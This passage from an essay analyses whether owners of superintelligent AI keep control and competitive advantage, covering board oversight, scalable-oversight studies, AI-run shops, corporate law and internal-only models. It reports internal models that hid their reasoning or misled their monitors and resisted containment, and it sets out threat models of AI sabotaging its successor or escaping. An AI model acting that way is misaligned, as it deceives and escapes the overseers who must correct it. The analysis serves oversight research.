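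Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on technological risks, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that a superintelligence would absorb its owner's power instead of adding to it. It would act too fast and on matters too complex for people to supervise, and a system pursuing goals has reason to resist restrictions that get in its way. A system working at 50 times human speed would do more than 12 years of human work in the 90 days between quarterly board meetings. At each meeting, the board would review that work from a summary the system had written.

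One reply is that developers can train an AI's aims directly, which no employer can do to a manager. They can also test the same system on thousands of simulated decisions before giving it any power. If its aims matched the owner's, the owner would benefit from its speed and could give it real authority without harm. But it is hard to know whether they match. In the model above, a board that believes α is 0.99 will look into only 1 per cent of decisions. If α is really 0.5, the company earns about half of what it could have, and the board has little chance of noticing.

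The other reply is that AI can check AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. This is encouraging for a board, which also has to judge between claims it can't investigate. But *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that supervision gets less reliable as the gap in ability grows. With a gap equivalent to 400 chess rating points, the weaker supervisor succeeded in about 52 per cent of debates but only 10 per cent of attempts to find hidden flaws in code. Both studies used models well below superintelligence, and the second suggests that a company would need checkers almost as capable as the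 system they check.

### AI in charge of real businesses

Anthropic has tried putting one AI in charge of another. In *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius runs a small shop in Anthropic's offices, in partnership with Andon Labs, a safety startup. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash.

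Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic doubts that the chief executive deserves the credit. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to the fact that they run on the same underlying model. A rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them was more effective.

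Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (June 2026) that he didn't think people could do much better than the AI running the vending machine in Anthropic's office. But Petersson sells this kind of system, and a vending machine is a simple business with friendly customers.

Running a full-sized shop has been harder. Andon Labs gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and a lease in San Francisco, and Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. People at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which they reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs is the legal employer,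 so people kept formal authority, and it's hard to say that Luna had real authority either. A commenter on *A model of the final phase* had listed memory and long-term thinking among the things AI lacks for the chief executive's job.

A clerk at a San Francisco store run by an AI manager, Luna, said it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which collects press reports. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Subordinates with local knowledge can have real authority over an AI manager, as they can over a human one.

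The AI had no human help in the latest trial. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* also reports that a service that prints funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

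Three days is too short to judge a new business, since most lose money at first. The ranking mainly shows that a poor performance measure can reward doing nothing, a standard problem in managers' pay too. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a year-long simulation, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Current models can therefore run a simplified business for a long time, but they are not yet like the adviser in the argument above, whose judgement is always better than the board's.

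### What directors must do themselves

Corporate law keeps formal authority with people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board manages the company or directs its management. The statute requires every director to be human, so a Delaware company can't give its superintelligence a seat on the board, however good its judgement.

Delaware's corporate statute lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and experts the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes these experts as persons, so it is unsettled whether a board could rely on an AI in the same way. The rule might cover the AI's analysis if an officer presented it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive.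 A board that approved an AI's merger plan just as quickly would take a similar risk. Delaware has since let companies protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which a Delaware court set out in *Caremark* (1996). They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore the problems reported. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the manufacturer's directors because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. A board that relied on a superintelligence for everything would need some way to learn about the AI's failures, and the AI's own reports would be weak evidence of a good-faith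 effort.

None of these duties requires directors to reach a different decision from the AI, or even to be capable of doing so. A board that met regularly, asked questions, read independent audits and approved every proposal would probably satisfy the law, even if real authority lay with the AI. The duties do give identifiable people a personal reason to ask what the system is doing, though those people may not be able to restrain it.

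### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much people should leave to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

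Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have "agency over the future". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

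Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished between AI governing society, which he rejects, and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and humans to keep supervising it when it helps build its successors. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" without changing what they build. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

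The two sides disagree less than their argument suggested. All of these executives argue that humans should keep formal authority, and all of their companies sell systems that take over more of the work on which decisions depend. The car comparison supports handing over decisions that are frequent, have an agreed measure of success and show their results quickly, but few of a board's most important decisions are like that. Amodei's distinction doesn't settle who should make those decisions either, because running a company is a task that an AI might complete from beginning to end, but it also involves governing the people who work there.

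## Whether the owner gains a lasting lead over competitors

A board can take longer to check its AI's proposals if no rival is close behind, so how much control people keep depends partly on how long the company stays ahead.

*Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991) sets out a test for whether a company's lead will last. The test assumes that companies hold different resources and that these differences are stable over time. A resource gives its owner a lasting lead only if it is valuable and rare, and competitors can't copy it or replace it with something that does the same job. For a hotel, the only beachfront site in town meets these conditions, but booking software that any hotel can buy does not.

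A superintelligence is valuable, and it is rare if only one company has it. It is less clear whether rivals can copy it. A rival that can't get the weights has to train its own system. Rivals could also compete without a superintelligence if slightly weaker AI is good enough for the company's customers.

Even a lasting lead can cost more than it earns. Parekh's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, against yearly revenue of about $81 billion and $70 billion at November's pace. If several companies each spend this much hoping to become the only owner of a superintelligence, their combined spending could exceed what it is worth.

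### If many companies have a superintelligence

If every competitor has a superintelligence, having one doesn't give a company an advantage. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026) makes this point about today's models, which companies can rent or download. It predicts that the advantage will come instead from how widely and responsibly a company's staff use them. That advantage might not last, since a superintelligence could reorganise the work better than the staff could.

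Chatterji and colleagues describe how AI turns expert labour, which used to be scarce and expensive, into a product that costs a lot to develop and almost nothing for each additional use. Suppose two companies own equally good systems that can review a contract for $2, when a lawyer would charge $1,000. If one company charges $900, the other can take its customers by charging $800, and so on until the price is only a little above $2. The customers get nearly all of the gain, and neither company recovers the cost of training its system. Prices would stay higher if the companies lacked the chips to serve everyone.

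Profit would therefore move to complements, the inputs that become more valuable as intelligence gets cheaper. Suppose every battery maker can get a thousand good designs a week, but only one has a factory that can build them and a permit to expand it. The designs alone are worth little, and the factory is worth more than before. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that companies could have more good ideas than they have the inputs to pursue.

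They name access to computing power and a company's internal data as other complements. An insurer with 30 years of claims records knows which houses flooded and what the repairs cost. A rival's superintelligence could estimate this from maps and weather data, but it couldn't deduce all of it.

Some companies would also profit for a while by adapting faster. In the standard theory that Chatterji and colleagues apply, a firm that reorganises more cheaply than its competitors keeps the difference in cost as temporary profit. If one bank can rebuild its lending around AI for $100 million and another needs $300 million, the first might earn up to $200 million more before the second catches up. New companies have the advantage of having nothing to rebuild, but large ones may get computing power more easily.

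Companies that have neither the AI nor a complement to it would do worst. Chatterji and colleagues point out that if only a few suppliers control the AI, they can charge higher prices to the firms that use it. Consumers might also have their own AI agents constantly looking for bargains. A travel agency, for example, would then pay more for its AI and earn less from its customers.

Secrets might not protect a company for long either. Chatterji and colleagues ask how long AI would take to uncover competitors' most valuable intellectual property. A superintelligence could buy a rival's product, analyse it and work out how the rival made it. American trade-secret law generally allows this, as well as independent discovery. A patent holder can stop even an independent inventor, so companies might patent more of what they now keep secret, although a superintelligence would also be good at inventing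 ways around patents.

Current prices fit this account only partly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's strongest public model costs $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than the model it replaced. Parekh lists the same top price for OpenAI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a widespread worry that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, will turn AI into a commodity. They say the best of these models can do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. But they put Anthropic's yearly revenue at more than $65 billion in August, and Parekh's figure for November is $81 billion, so customers were still paying for the better model. Neither figure shows how much was profit.

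### The argument for a decisive lead

If only one company has a superintelligence, its lead might grow until nobody could catch up. The premises of this argument are that AI speeds up AI research, that a short lead in time therefore becomes a large lead in capability, that the leader can use this capability to gain market power or some other kind of power, and that rivals can't copy the system in time.

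According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The blog argues there is a good chance that whichever of them is a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers will soon have AI vastly more powerful than all its competitors' systems. How soon depends on how fast AI improves after that point.

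The first premise relies on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace suggests that part of this has begun. The AI can also improve the equipment it runs on. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) describes how OpenAI used Astra to write code for its own Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a model, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

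Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take recursive self-improvement (RSI) seriously but see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against full RSI today, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would by definition be better than the reviewers at open-ended research.

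### Three months at ten times the pace

Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. In the next three months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. Its rival, still working at the old pace, reaches the point where the leader was when the speedup began. The rival is still only three months behind on the calendar, but at the old pace it would need 30 months to reach the leader's current position.

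A company 30 months behind the leaders in December 2026 would be using the AI of June 2024, which could not reliably finish a day's programming without help. It would struggle to sell that AI to anyone who could get the current kind.

The result depends heavily on the rival's pace. If the rival works at r times the old pace during those three months, the leader's advantage at the end, in months of former progress, is

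3 + 3 × (10 − r)

| Rival's pace (r) | Leader's advantage after three months |
|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 30 months |
| 2 | 27 months |
| 5 | 18 months |
| 8 | 9 months |
| 10 (same as the leader) | 3 months |

In the last row, the lead in capability doesn't grow, and the lead in time shrinks. The rival is behind by an amount of progress that used to take three months, but it can now cover that in about nine days.

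Rivals can speed up either by building an AI nearly as good themselves or by buying the leader's. Liberty mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, although Meta competes with Anthropic. A leader that sold its best system would help its rivals move down the table, which is one reason it might not sell.

If the rival gets the same tenfold speed-up after the first three months, the gap stays at 30 months of progress at the old pace. But if each generation of AI speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every three months, from 10 to 20 to 40 times the old one, and the rival follows the same path three months later. The gap is then 30 months of progress at the old pace after three months, 60 after six and 120 after nine. The fourth premise matters most in this case, because a rival that stays three months behind on the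 same path still falls further behind in capability.

### If computing power is the limit

Limited computing power can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose a third of research time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Work that took 30 days now takes 12, with 10 days of waiting and two days of other work. Research is then 2.5 times faster instead of ten, so three months of it produce only as much progress as 7.5 months did before.

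A rival with more chips could then catch up. If it gets equally good AI and has twice as many chips, it waits half as long and finishes the same work in seven days. It moves at about 4.3 times the old pace, compared with the leader's 2.5, and closes the 7.5-month gap in a little over four months. In this example, the company with the most chips wins, even though another company had the better AI first. A superintelligence might find ways to learn as much from fewer experiments, which would help the leader again.

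Safety measures also take time and computing power. Mink reports in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that it estimated that monitoring its agents takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them. Two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead, so a leader that expected its rivals to be less careful would have a reason to skip the pause.

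### How quickly rivals copy

To catch up, competitors can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, train their own models on its models' answers, or steal its weights. The best public measure of this delay is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that because the model didn't change. Several earlier models were two to six months behind at launch, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

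The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

The lag of open-weight models doesn't seem to be disappearing. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on one index and found that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The doubt was justified, since Raschka found a lag of 93 days on 3 December, using a different index from the same company.

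The leader could still gain a decisive lead even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. If progress became ten times faster, a 93-day lag would equal about 31 months of progress at today's pace. Rivals would have to copy much faster to keep the gap in capability from growing. They might manage this, because they would have better AI too. But copying could also slow down, since a leader that kept its system private would give rivals no answers to train on. Raschka's measure covers only models that the public can use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

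### How close the leading companies are

The leading models are much closer to each other than to the open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI were level again on Parekh's scoreboard, at 174 each.

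No company led in everything. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index when it came out, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Since AI research involves a lot of programming, the company with the highest overall score may not be the one whose AI speeds up its research most.

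These scores also come from models that can't yet replace a researcher. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The argument for a decisive lead applies to more capable AI than this, so close scores today don't show that the companies would stay close.

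Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, wrote in a 5 September post, which Liberty reproduces, that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it wasn't generally available. He said productivity had jumped so much that his team brought some of its plans forward by six months.

This is one manager's description of his own product, given two days after OpenAI announced it. The six months separate two planned dates for shipping software, and plans can change for many reasons. The gain also didn't show up as a lasting lead in models, since Opus 5.5 matched Astra's score by October. Anthropic may have had a similar private advantage. Mink points out that OpenAI's research figures include no comparison with competitors, so they can't show a lead.

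Releasing a model may not end such an advantage. On 8 September, five days after announcing Astra, OpenAI credited its Navier–Stokes proof to a "next-generation" model significantly more capable than Astra. OpenAI was already using this better model when customers were just getting access to Astra. Liberty asks whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses", that is, whether each unreleased model helps build the next before rivals catch up with the last. Nobody outside the companies can answer that yet, because the public scores leave out unreleased models.

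A company's lead also depends on how well it uses its AI. Liberty suggests multiplying the quality of the model by how well the organisation uses it, so a company with a slightly weaker model might get more done by using it better. This helps rivals as long as people organise the work. A superintelligence could organise the work itself, so its owner would probably have both the better model and the better use of it.

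### Turning capability into market power

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI capability quickly turns into power. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but they think the pace at which it transforms society will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so it would have no sole owner.

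Slow adoption can make a short lead in AI worthless or very valuable. Suppose the owner of a superintelligence designs a cancer drug in January and a rival becomes able to do the same in April. Neither can sell the drug for years, so the three-month head start alone gains the owner little. But if the owner applied for a patent in January, it can keep the rival from selling that drug for about 20 years from the filing date.

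An owner that expected to lose its lead would therefore use it to acquire things that rivals couldn't copy. It might patent whole families of drugs, sign long contracts for chips, or buy sites that already have a connection to the power grid. By the time everyone had a superintelligence, it would own many of the complements that profits were moving to. This seems a more likely route to a lasting lead than staying ahead in AI indefinitely, because it works even if rivals catch up. But the owner would need money and sellers who don't yet know what their assets will be worth.

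Limited demand for extra intelligence is another obstacle. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommends Fable for hard, complex or long tasks. A household that wants its tax return done correctly won't pay much more for a system that also understands quantum gravity. The lead is worth most where customers pay to beat someone else. A trading firm that predicts prices slightly better than its competitors can take money from all of them, and each side in a billion-dollar lawsuit wants the better lawyer. The owner could become very rich in such markets while gaining little in others.

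Competition law restricts how a company may use its lead more than it restricts having one. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court distinguished companies that deliberately acquire or keep monopoly power from those that grow because their product is better. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it added that merely charging monopoly prices is lawful. A company would not break American antitrust law just because its better AI gave it a monopoly, but it could do so by making customers promise not to use other suppliers, or by buying competitors. European law is stricter about prices and prohibits dominant firms from charging unfair ones.

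Courts are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled against the company in August 2024. In that time, a company whose research ran at ten times the old pace would make progress that used to take almost 40 years. A court could still order the company to share its technology or sell part of its business, but the market would have changed greatly by then.

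Governments can act much faster when they treat AI as a security matter. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. The company could no longer sell its best products, but the order still let its American employees use them. A similar order against the sole owner of a superintelligence would reduce its income at once but might barely slow the research that kept it ahead.

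## Selling the system or keeping it for internal use

The order against Anthropic ended sales of its two best models but let its American staff keep using them. A company that owned a superintelligence might choose the same arrangement without being ordered to. The company could sell access, as AI companies do now, or use the system to enter other industries and compete with firms that would otherwise be its customers. It could also use the system to build a successor.

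### Where computing power earns most

All three uses need chips, and a chip serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. To maximize profit, a company should put each unit of computing power where it earns the most, after subtracting the harm a sale does by strengthening rivals. Rivals gain from a sale if they are the buyers, as Meta is with Claude, or if they train their own models on the system's answers.

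A company with 100 blocks of chips might earn $10 million a month from the first block it uses to serve customers, and $50,000 less from each further block than from the one before, because the remaining buyers will pay less. Each block that serves customers would also do $1 million of harm a month to the company's lead. In research on the next model, the first block might be worth $13 million a month, and each further block $100,000 less than the one before. The company would do best with 40 blocks for customers and 60 for research, because the last block in each use would then be worth about $7 million a month after subtracting the harm, and moving a block would gain nothing.

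If the AI gets better at research, the company moves blocks away from customers:

| Value of the first block in research | Blocks for customers | Blocks for research |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | 40 | 60 |
| $16 million | 20 | 80 |
| $19 million | 0 | 100 |

In the last row, even the hundredth block is worth about $9 million when used for research. The best customer would pay $10 million for a block, but selling it would do $1 million of harm, so the company stops selling even though customers want the product as much as before. If each block sold did $4 million of harm, the company would stop selling in the second row.

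The same test applies to entering another industry. A block that designs drugs for the company's own pharmaceutical business must be worth more than $7 million in the first row and more than $9 million in the last. This use doesn't give rivals the model, but the company would need laboratories and permits, and drug companies that buy its AI might stop buying it.

The result depends on chips being scarce. If the company could rent unlimited extra blocks for $5 million each, it would use 80 blocks to serve customers however valuable its research became, because each of those sales would more than cover the cost of its chips. AI companies treat chips as scarce. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo to investors, headed "Compute is the ballgame", in which OpenAI planned to increase its computing capacity from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025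 to 30 gigawatts by 2030.

The number of companies that have such a system also matters. If a competitor sells one that is just as good, refusing to sell doesn't keep it from anyone, so each sale does almost no harm. A sole owner therefore has the strongest reason to stop selling.

### Why companies keep selling

The example leaves out how the company pays for its chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. He puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, its cash at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure for the commitments, and Parekh's November total was higher.

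The share sale raised another $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Together with the earlier cash, that would cover about a quarter of Mowshowitz's total. The payments are spread over years, but Anthropic can't make them all without customers or much more money from investors. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, so Anthropic can't count on them.

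For now, sales pay for research, though serving customers also uses chips that research could use. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop". Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such self-improvement.

Customers also provide information, because they use a model for thousands of purposes its developers never thought of and complain when it fails. A company that used its AI only for AI research would learn how well the AI designs experiments but not whether it can run a payroll. This would be a handicap if the company later wanted to enter other industries. Sarah Friar of OpenAI makes the commercial case for selling in *The Work Now Within Reach*, arguing that OpenAI's existing products give new capabilities a direct route to customers. A company that stopped selling for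 two years would have to rebuild that route.

People would probably demand access to a system that could cure diseases, but they might also object to the release of one that could take their jobs. American antitrust law seldom forces a company to sell. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court held that companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, even if they have a monopoly. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. An AI company that cut off a competitor after years of profitable sales would be closer to that case than one that had never sold its system.

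### Limited and delayed releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security holes, to 11 partner companies and about 40 other organisations instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack capabilities. It released Astra in September, starting with selected organisations. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's researchers had by then learned how to work with the model, and that public access didn't immediately remove this advantage.

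Anthropic also has a model it doesn't plan to release, called Model 2, which it describes as one of many such exploratory versions that it trains. Staff use it heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well AI can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for the later Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to competitors.

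Model 2 looks like the product of a company that values internal use more than sales, since it is better at research and may lack the general skills that customers pay for. But a company that held a model back for safety would behave much the same way, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the decision alone.

Some of the people who build these models think the strongest ones should be kept for internal use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) says many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring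 them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. The companies' actions partly support the report, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

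### Patel's proposal to release models first

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the leading companies to stop releasing anything close to the models they use for their own research. Releasing a model slows that research because the company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills that AI research doesn't require, such as making slides. If new models start replacing office workers, each release could also provoke voters and governments, while internal research attracts less attention.

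Patel thinks the benefits of releasing a model are also shrinking, because reaching superintelligence first would earn far more than extra sales of current AI. In the example above, research becomes more valuable and sales become less profitable, so the company has two reasons to move chips away from customers. As progress speeds up, the same delay in releasing a model leaves the public's AI further behind the company's.

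*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter by the investment firm Situational Awareness as evidence. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year, and that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These figures come from an investor, not from Anthropic. They don't show that internal use has reduced sales, since Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter.

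Patel's second argument is that a model unfit for the public is even less fit to build its successor. A disobedient AI inside the company could corrupt the next model's training data or leave security holes through which that model could escape. If the company's monitoring can't catch a customer using the model to make a biological weapon, Patel sees no reason to trust it to catch such sabotage. He proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to make a model safe before releasing it. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up.

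This argument works better for disobedient models than for obedient ones. A model that did whatever its user asked would be dangerous if a terrorist used it, but much less so if only screened employees did. A company can also watch its own use more closely than that of millions of customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools. If an alert suggests that the model has broken a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But if nobody knows whether a model is obedient, screening employees doesn't help, and Patel's comparison seems right.

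AdamYedidia found most of the essay convincing but doubted that 90 days of public use without incident would show a model to be safe for self-improvement. Patel's exception for AI research adds to this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do such research, public use will reveal little about how the model behaves while doing it.

Anthropic partly agrees with Patel. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. But Anthropic's answer is to make training and internal use safer, or to slow down, and it doesn't treat public release as a condition for research.

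Mills also describes a compromise in which the strongest AI stays inside the company and outsiders get products based on it, for example in science or business. A drug company could buy a new molecule without getting access to the model that designed it. The owner would still earn money, and rivals would have fewer of the model's answers to learn from. But the public would get little of the experience with the model that Patel wants people to have.

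### Waiting before using a new model for research

A company can also keep a new model out of its own research for a while without releasing it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress impose speed limits on the whole industry, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first that a government agency could lengthen substantially.

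*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these waits would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In the project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

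Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run waits. He thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Investors didn't seem worried. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although other news may have contributed.

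Lifland supports the waits but wants longer ones, and would prefer a pause in AI research while the United States seeks an international agreement to slow down. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate.

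Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He thinks AI can be made safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These views explain why he opposes a general halt, but they are a weaker reason for waiting 14 days instead of 30. Rivalry with other American companies explains the short wait better, since a company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't.

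A fixed wait also takes up more of each development cycle as research speeds up. If a company produces a new model every 90 days, today's 14-day wait is about a sixth of the cycle. If it produces one every 30 days, the same wait is nearly half. A 60-day wait would then last two full cycles, so each model would be two generations old before it could help with research. The rule would slow AI down most when progress was fastest, which is what its supporters want, but the company would also have the most to gain by breaking it then.

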